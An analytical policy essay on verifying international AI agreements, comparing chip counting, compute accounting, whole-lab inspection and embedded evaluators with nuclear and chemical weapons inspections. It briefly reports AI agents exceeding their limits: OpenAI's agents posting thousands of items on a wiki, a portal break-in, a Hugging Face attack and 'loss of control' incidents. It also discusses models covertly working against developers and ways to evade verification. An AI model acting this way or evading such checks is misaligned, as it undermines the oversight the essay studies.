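She works through three examples. The Open Source Information System, which she rates highly, is a database that collects news, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts on nuclear topics from the web twice a day. It tags new items by country and facility, and software ranks them by relevance before an analyst decides which to keep. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's consent, to track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Such a database might have picked up the thousands of posts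 that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, but probably not the break-in at the Medicare portal, which left no public trace. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a summary of research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns that fake material, including manipulated satellite images, could also mislead this kind of analysis.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about trade in uranium ore, and they can report more often. AI companies already publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and tests, and Krawec suggests adding incidents, audits and detailed test results. She acknowledges that the companies could stop reporting at any time.

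The inventory of physical material gets a low rating. Its AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec calls the idea sound but sees no prospect of it soon, because no central body has the power to demand such lists.

Krawec's ratings measure how easily somebody could start using a tool, not how much the tool would reveal. Anyone can build a public database because it contains only public information. A hardware inventory would be much more useful to an authority, and the main obstacle she identifies would disappear if a treaty gave the authority the right to demand one. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for people drafting a treaty, though it works well for researchers today.

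### Uranium, chips and copies

Belfield conceded that nobody can count finished models the way they count uranium. Enriched uranium is scarce and cannot be copied, but an employee can copy a model's weights overnight. Because the original stays in place, a material balance cannot detect the copying.

A model's abilities are also harder to check than a stock of uranium. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, finds no equivalent for what a model can do. It adds that, unlike nuclear inspectors, people who verify a model's capabilities have to be as capable as the people they inspect. An authority that relied on capability tests would have to hire engineers nearly as good as the developer's.

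Belfield argued that training is different because it needs hardware that inspectors can count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and considers ways to track where they are. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 5,000 and retires 2,000, it should have 103,000. If inspectors count 102,500, then 500 are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap.

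Even that small gap could matter, because 500 H100 chips running at half their rated speed would take about 47 days to perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling for a new model under the superintelligence agreement. They would need well over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Counting chips is therefore a fairly good way to rule out a secret training run at the frontier, but it is less reliable for smaller runs.

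Counting chips also doesn't show what they computed, which inspectors would have to establish in other ways. Nor is there a fixed number of missing chips that should cause concern. The significant quantity of uranium has stayed at 25 kg for decades, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold each year. If so, a number of missing chips that was harmless three years ago could now do what would then have taken 27 times as many. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so counting chips does little about stolen weights or what a company does internally with a finished model.

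### States, companies and the exempt powers

Companies run many nuclear plants, just as they build most frontier AI, but the IAEA's agreements are with states. A national authority usually collects the companies' records and passes them to the IAEA. In the EU, operators report directly to the European Commission, which sends its own inspectors and works alongside the IAEA. An AI authority could use either arrangement.

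A more important difference is that an AI company might lie to its own government. Nuclear safeguards treat the state as the suspect because the state would build the bomb. An AI company's home state might sincerely believe the declaration it passed on, especially if it had no way to check. If the authority compared only the government's report with the law, it could certify a false declaration without either the authority or the government knowing, so it would need to see the company's own records.

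The most serious problem with the analogy is probably that nuclear inspection largely exempts the great powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and does not require them to accept comprehensive safeguards. All five have voluntarily agreed to let the IAEA inspect some civilian facilities, but not their weapons programmes. The full system applies to countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Canada. An AI authority that excused the leading powers in the same way would leave out most frontier developers.

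*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA depends on its members' consent and cannot enforce anything alone, and predicts that an AI agency would face the same constraints. Wasil and colleagues' *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that such an agency might win the consent of the United States and China by giving leading AI nations permanent seats or extra decision-making power. The superintelligence agreement goes further and gives both countries vetoes.

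Arms control between the superpowers may be a closer precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both powers accepted foreigners at some of their most sensitive sites because each got the same access in return. But the inspectors worked for the two governments, and the treaty gave other countries no right to the inspectors' findings.

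## Inspecting AI developers and data centres

An inspector at an AI company would have to reconstruct a computation from the chips that performed it, the company's records, the finished model and what staff remember. Nobody can see or weigh a computation, unlike the missiles of known size that American inspectors looked for at the gate of the missile plant in Votkinsk.

### What an inspector could examine

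Counting chips is the simplest job for inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes inspectors who visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately at any data centre whose owner lets inspectors in. The count gives an upper limit on how much computing the site can do.

Inspectors might one day be able to verify a chip's location without a visit. The chip would respond to messages from servers around the world, and the response times would show how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 km per millisecond, so if its reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. This reveals only a rough location, which owners might prefer. But the method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and today's chips probably don't protect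 that key well enough.

Electricity records show whether the chips were busy. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full load use about 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. If the meter shows far more power than the declared work needs, the inspector has reason to ask for an explanation. Power use is weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. According to *Mechanisms*, it is difficult to tell training from other work by power use when a government is trying to disguise the training.

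To check whether a data centre has hosted a forbidden training run, inspectors need its own records of which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. In "compute accounting", the operator keeps a register of these jobs and inspectors verify it. The operator then shows that the chip-hours not covered by the register were too few for a forbidden run.

Training logs let inspectors test part of the register. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 equal segments and saves a snapshot of the model after each one. An inspector picks 20 segments at random, repeats the recorded computation for each and compares the result with the saved snapshot. If the developer falsified 10% of the segments, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

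1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

With 30 segments, the chance rises to about 96%. Repeating 20 segments takes only 2% of the original computation. It is hard to find somewhere to do this, because both sides would have to trust the computers, which would hold the developer's code and model. An honest repeat may also differ slightly from the original, since chips can round numbers in a different order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists another unsolved problem, recognising code or data designed to pass such a check.

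Inspectors can learn some of what a model can do by testing it, provided they have the right model. Some AI chips have a protected area that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. Inspectors could use this area to confirm that the weights they tested match the ones in use. *Mechanisms* expected basic versions of this check soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

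A test of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to see both the model and how developers monitor and control it. In a precedent for earlier access, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

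Internal messages show what staff knew and when. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, four weeks before the company wrote to Australia. An inspector who could read OpenAI's messages might have found out what happened during those four weeks.

Interviews can give inspectors information that isn't in documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it interviewed key employees as well as using internal documents and written answers. Inspectors can compare what different people say, and staff may mention a problem the inspectors had not thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes this point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But interviews are weak evidence of compliance if the people who know about a violation can give consistent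 false accounts.

### How often to check

A worked example shows how quickly a large data centre could complete a run. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and suppose that training uses 40% of that capacity. These inputs are illustrative, though close to what H100s can do. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the site performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10^24 FLOP

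The model in the earlier example needed 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This site would finish it in

(1.2 × 10^25) ÷ (3.46 × 10^24) ≈ 3.5 days

An inspector who came once a month could miss eight such runs between visits. An unannounced monthly visit at a random time would coincide with any particular run only about 12% of the time, and even a weekly visit would do so only about half the time.

An authority probably could not afford to visit every large data centre twice a week. It would need cameras, meters and logs that work continuously and that the operator cannot alter afterwards. Inspectors could then check them at longer intervals, much as the IAEA relies on seals between visits.

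Those records would have to be very accurate. The same site could perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. To rule out an undeclared run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, the operator would have to account for all but 8% of that capacity. For the EU's threshold of 10^25, it would have to account for all but 0.8%. Meters and logs with an error of a few per cent could therefore rule out an undeclared run at California's threshold but not at the EU's. The tolerable error will also shrink as algorithms improve.

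A smaller site with 5,000 chips would need about 69 days for the run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, at the same speed per chip. *Mechanisms* warns that several sites of this size might be used together for one run, so an authority might have to monitor fairly small data centres. To find undeclared sites, *Mechanisms* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips.

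Limits on hardware could reduce the need for checks. *Mechanisms* suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry enough data to answer users' questions in text but too little for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables and switches but not the company's code. However, reinforcement learning spends much of its computation on generating answers, so chips that only generate text could still contribute to training.

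### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from a team mostly at RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and divides verification into four parts. Two are checks on declared work, which test whether the developer produced its models as it claims and whether those models have the required properties. The other two are checks for undeclared work, one in known data centres and one in hidden ones. The report proposes six layers of verification, each of which could contribute to all four parts.

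| Layer | What it involves | State in 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Some features common; verification needs research | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs research; some versions could fit existing chips | The best versions need new hardware beside the chips |
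| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | Needs research and trusted computers | Hard to match physical measurements to particular work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Usable with little preparation | Some people lie well |
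| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | In use for other purposes | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Methods of inspection are useful together because they miss different things. Security features in chips could eventually give the most precise account of declared computing work, but they give no information about a data centre that inspectors do not know exists. An employee who has worked there could tell inspectors where it is, but might not know how much computing it does, which a power meter could help establish.

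If three layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation and they fail independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. Whistleblowing and interviews may not fail independently, because a government that can frighten employees into silence weakens both.

For now, an authority would have to rely mainly on physical inspection and people. The RAND team judged that states could probably circumvent the chip, network and sensor layers until research had advanced considerably. *Mechanisms* reached a similar conclusion about most of the technical methods it examined. It described slow connections between groups of chips as more promising, and these would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. It also described as promising one kind of secure processor that operates beside an AI chip and can, for example, compare the chip's memory with the declared work. Engineers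 could probably design and test a version of this processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

The RAND team warns that verification could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. A device that records what a chip does may also be able to switch it off, so the team suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A rule may also be a bad one even if inspectors can verify compliance with it. For example, they could prove that a training run stayed under 10^25 operations without learning whether the model was safe.

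### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes using human inspectors instead of most of this technology. Choussat and Khoja, researchers at the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published the essay in AI Frontiers in August. They want the United States and China to agree to slow AI development, but an authority that only wanted information could use the same inspection scheme.

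Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could walk through offices and data centres, examine hardware and question employees. They would also have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to that of a company's head of security, but without the power to run anything.

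They argue that the scheme needs no new technology because companies already monitor their own work closely. They write that most companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log every experiment. Giving inspectors access might require little more than new user accounts. To enforce a ban on AI systems that design their successors without human direction, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out what each was for. To enforce limits on later training, they could read the datasets and see which skills the company was trying to improve.

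*Mechanisms* also states that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Much of this technology is meant to let inspectors check a company without learning its secrets. If two governments are willing to show each other those secrets, they can do without much of it.

The scheme's main drawback is that it would open companies to auditors from a rival country. Choussat and Khoja accept this, but they think the companies' secrets are leaking already. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, while foreign agencies can bribe insiders or hack the network. This argument is less persuasive than they suggest, because companies can tighten their security, and a government that thought its secrets were badly protected would be more likely to fix that than to let in its rival's auditors. How far inspectors could work without seeing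 unrelated secrets is a separate problem, which other industries have had to solve.

Another objection is that a country could open its known companies to inspection and develop AI at undisclosed sites. Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, comparing those records with the chips at declared sites, and checking satellite images and electricity use for signs of any missing chips. This could plausibly detect a project with 100,000 chips, but it is less likely to detect one with a few thousand, especially if the chips were sold before anyone kept good records.

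Inspectors might also be unable to read everything a company's employees write. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each write 50 messages a day. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each message would read 2,880 in eight hours, so reading them all would take about 35 inspectors. Choussat and Khoja expect AI agents to search the records and pass suspicious items to people.

Investigators have tried this at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at the company. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A permanent team would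 have more time to check such results, but whether whole-lab inspection is ready depends partly on AI agents that did not work well in August.

The company also produces most of the records that inspectors would read. On-site visits and interviews help, since staff would find it hard to keep up a false set of logs with inspectors sitting beside them. Even so, Choussat and Khoja probably overstate the case when they call detecting forbidden training runs largely trivial. They compare it to counting nuclear warheads, but a warhead is easier to identify than a research project whose purpose is open to interpretation.

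Finally, either government might refuse or later expel the inspectors. Choussat and Khoja answer that both countries face the same dangers from reckless development, and that a country left outside could slow its rival through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. That threat could undermine the inspections, because a government that expects sabotage has a good reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres. Iran already accuses its attackers of using inspectors as cover.

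### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, two American developers promised outsiders a limited version of this access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would bring in a team of safety evaluators and give them desks, badges and access to its training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators could publish key findings about risks, incidents, practices and their own access, without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

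Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, that there were no settled standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September, which included giving a company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Both companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Reuters' source said that Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

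On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need permission to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

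OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Team and period | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced in October | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
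| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, snapshots from training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

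METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes the firm closer to a contractor than an inspector.

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat, Von Arx told NPR, and only two seem to have permission to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that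 standards for such work do not exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen their access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilots do not fulfil the pledge.

By 4 December it was doubtful whether Apollo could answer its main question, whether models might covertly work against their developer. Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale thought it might not reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

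Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to what it promised but is still small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that Anthropic compares evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

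In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR spent about 11 weeks from mid-August studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how fast the company's models were improving. It concluded in November that progress was about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the acceleration, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could hardly have measured this without inside access, because the evidence included test scores for unreleased models.

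Readers can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic redacted the more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who conceded that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. The concern about speeding up rivals is fair if you share METR's worry about fast progress, but readers have to trust Anthropic about what the redactions contain.

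### Access by permission and access by right

The European Commission can fine a developer that withholds an answer or gives a misleading one, but an evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can at most complain in public. Both companies choose their own evaluators and have no legal duty to renew the arrangement. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its announcement mentions no government that will receive them, so a foreign ministry will see only the redacted report available to everyone else.

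In some ways, though, these evaluators have already gone further than the regulator. METR's team entered Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's promise, whereas negotiating and ratifying a treaty would probably take years. Evaluators at both companies are examining models that no customer can use, and the EU's legal powers are most open to dispute for such models. When the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model, it could in principle choose people who have worked on these pilots, as long as they had no conflict of interest. They would then work under the Commission's legal powers.

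Under the pilots' terms, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An international authority could adopt this term almost unchanged. If every inspector published this information, members could see which companies were withholding evidence and which rights the treaty still lacked.

Without such a treaty, a government can still seek information through the courts. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and order its staff to testify under oath. California's attorney general can also subpoena records and testimony before filing a suit, and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. But an international authority could not issue such subpoenas to a Californian company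 unless a treaty and American law gave it the power.

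## Protecting commercial and military secrets

A treaty that let inspectors read a developer's records would also put those records within reach of more people. Much of the evidence that a model is safe would help somebody copy or misuse it. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't help anyone make a nerve agent. Its best evidence is a log of thousands of attempts to get that help, including the few that worked before engineers blocked them. The log would reassure an inspector, but an attacker could try the same methods on other companies' models, and a rival could learn how the safeguards work.

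### What a leak would do

Dangerous test results would probably do the most harm if they leaked. A transcript in which a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen may be only a few pages long. Anyone could read it without special equipment, and nobody could retract it. A list of unpatched software flaws is also dangerous, but only until the software's makers fix them.

Stolen weights are harder to use, because the thief needs expensive chips to run the model. But a thief who has the chips gets all the model's abilities and can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't undo the theft.

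A leak about military uses would mainly harm one country, since a rival might learn where that country's AI system fails in combat or which data centre to attack in a war. Leaked training methods would mostly cause commercial harm, though a method that made training much cheaper would also help careless developers move faster. Methods are the easiest secret to steal without a trace, because an inspector can remember them.

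Leaked customer data would hurt the people and businesses that use the model. The authority would rarely need this data except to reconstruct an incident. METR's evaluators at Anthropic work without it.

### When secrecy makes an agreement impossible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states build weapons at great expense instead of agreeing on limits because inspectors see more than they came to check. Without that problem, a state could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors in. An agreement therefore works only if inspection reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

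They derive this from a formal model of bargaining between two states. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Country B promises not to train models above some limit, and country A inspects. Cheating would gain B 60 units if A missed it and cost B 40 if A caught it. If p is the chance that A catches a violation, B has no reason to cheat when

40p ≥ 60(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.6

The agreement is worth 30 units to A. But A's inspectors also pick up unrelated secrets, which A could use against B if it broke the agreement. Suppose these would be worth 40 units if inspection were thorough enough to catch every violation, and proportionally less if it were looser. A will keep the agreement when

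40p ≤ 30, so p ≤ 0.75

Any inspection scheme with a 60% to 75% chance of catching a violation would satisfy both countries.

Suppose B also trains military models in the same building, so the secrets would be worth 60 units. A will keep the agreement only if 60p ≤ 30, or p ≤ 0.5. B will still cheat if p is below 0.6, so no level of inspection works, even if both countries want the agreement.

Several changes could rescue it:

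| Change to the second case | Lowest chance of detection that deters B | Highest chance that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Inspectors use a device that answers only their question, which cuts the value of the exposed secrets to 35 | 60% | 86% |
| B improves its security by moving some secrets to another building, which cuts their value to 45 | 60% | 67% |
| Satellites and chip sales records catch 30% of violations without a visit | 60% | 65% |

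In the last row, inspectors can safely catch half of the violations that the satellites and sales records miss, so the total is 30% plus half of 70%, or 65%.

The superpowers made a change of this kind before they signed the 1987 missile treaty. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. In the second round, it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor at the gate would detect missiles of the banned type without revealing anything about the other missiles made there. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this scheme but thought it would reveal enough.

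Coe and Vaynman also found that how much inspectors need to see depends on what a state promises to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. Like a battleship, a huge training run is hard to hide. An authority would have to see far more to check how a company uses a finished model internally, as it would with aircraft.

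The theory is limited to military secrets. If training methods leaked, a company could lose its lead without any effect on the balance of power, and governments negotiating a treaty might accept that loss more readily than the company would. The theory also assumes that both sides want to negotiate. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats why adversaries negotiate as a question to settle before enforcement.

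### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for inspecting sites that hold secrets unrelated to the inspection. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or undeclared, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the timetable. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes the vote that can stop an inspection.

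| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection by a three-quarters majority |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | The OPCW tells the host which site they will visit |
| 12 hours after they land | The host must have begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The host must have accepted the requested boundary of the site or proposed another |
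| 36 hours after | The inspectors must have reached the boundary |
| 108 hours after | The host must have let them inside |

A challenge inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Wasil writes that it can begin within 12 hours of notification, but a reluctant host could keep inspectors outside an undeclared site for four and a half days after they land. At a declared chemical plant, the host must bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours and may brief them for no more than three hours before letting them in.

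Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases admit only one inspector to a room.

In return, a host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let them look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security but may not use that as an excuse to hide a violation. Inspectors must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant, and nobody from the requesting or inspected country may serve on the team. The team's report must describe how far the host cooperated.

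Britain practised these inspections at its own government sites. A British official told Tucker's workshop that no building is too sensitive to allow some form of access. He also said that inspectors grew suspicious when a host was too helpful, because they felt they were being led.

An AI authority could copy the duty to offer an alternative, but the rest of the procedure needs changes. A host that logged off its computers would hide most of what AI inspectors came to see. Recording the vehicles that leave the site would also achieve little, because a developer can send a model out over a network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. The developer would have to preserve its logs and record large outgoing transfers as soon as it was notified of an inspection, and inspectors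 would need a way to check that it had.

### Why nobody has used the procedure

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there are no reports of a request since.

Syria is strong evidence against the hopeful explanation that the threat of inspection was enough to deter cheating. Since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of chemical weapons that Syria had never declared, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Masterson (2021), in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, suggests that the lack of any precedent may have led Assad's government to think it could keep such weapons at little risk. That is plausible,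 though she acknowledges that nobody can be certain of the regime's reasons.

Requesting an inspection also carries risks for the requesting state. It must submit the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted phone line, and it may provoke a request against its own sites. Tucker lists both concerns, along with ordinary political calculation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites the disarmament expert Paul Walker, who asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical sites to bomb them in 2018. The concerns Tucker lists may be part of the answer.

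The OPCW points to a different reason: states ask for other kinds of mission. Its experts have gone to Syria, Britain, Germany and Ukraine, among other places, without one member having to formally challenge another. A victim state can also use this route, whereas it cannot request a challenge inspection on its own territory, as RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* points out. In November 2026 Britain called for the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

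Practical obstacles probably matter less, since the other missions went ahead. Still, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their countries. The organisation is now missing a quarter of its annual budget, mainly because the United States has not paid its full dues, and it planned to pause operations in December 2026.

The burden on the requesting state and the availability of easier alternatives together best explain the record. An AI authority could reduce that burden by letting its own staff start an inspection, or by letting a government show its evidence to one senior official. An annual quota of short-notice visits, like the one in the 1987 missile treaty, would also help, because routine visits don't imply an accusation.

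### UNSCOM and the spies

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and supplied intelligence, including photographs from American spy planes. The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

According to research by Gregory Koblentz that Coe and Vaynman cite, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors had good reason to ask for access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme. But a tour of a palace would also reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem, because it both concealed weapons programmes and protected Saddam. Almost all the inspections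 Iraq obstructed were of palaces or Special Security Office sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days. Some of the bombs hit the security services that guarded Saddam. The press reported the spying within weeks, and UNSCOM never returned. Its successor hired inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments, but Iraq did not admit them until November 2002.

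By then, senior American officials had come to treat Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had banned weapons. It had none, and had suspended its programmes by 1996. The officials' suspicion was understandable, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until a defection exposed it. Koblentz found no evidence for a common alternative explanation of Iraq's behaviour, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. If Koblentz is right, Iraq kept inspectors out partly to protect Saddam, and the United States invaded in 2003 partly because it misunderstood that motive.

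*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an authority could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules. This presumption makes stalling harder, but it is safe only if the party has no other serious reason to refuse, such as a government's suspicion that the inspectors are spying.

A neutral inspectorate is the usual remedy. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. International bodies run only 21% of the mechanisms but conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications. These numbers are small, and they describe what treaties provide for, which may never happen. UNSCOM was an international body, but its neutrality depended on who was in its teams.

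### Confidentiality rules for an authority

The clearest lesson from Iraq is that intelligence should flow only one way. Governments could give the authority tips about a secret data centre, but inspectors would give them only the findings that all members receive. This protects the inspected country from becoming a target. However, the authority would receive fewer tips, because intelligence agencies like to learn whether their information was right. The superintelligence agreement described earlier instead passes everything unfiltered to the United States and China.

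Tiered access would limit how much any one person could leak. Member governments might receive only conclusions, while the authority's analysts would see test scores and incident reports. A few inspectors would read the dangerous transcripts and training methods at the developer's site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW similarly keeps the detailed appendix to an inspection report under its own protection. But governments would have to act on findings without seeing the evidence, and an analyst comparing two developers' scores might never learn that one had used an easier test.

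If the authority tests a model on the developer's premises, the weights never leave. But the developer could record the authority's questions and train its next model to answer them well, so the authority has secrets to protect too. The authority also could not repeat a test if the developer had since deleted the model. If somebody built the trusted computers described earlier, they would solve part of this problem.

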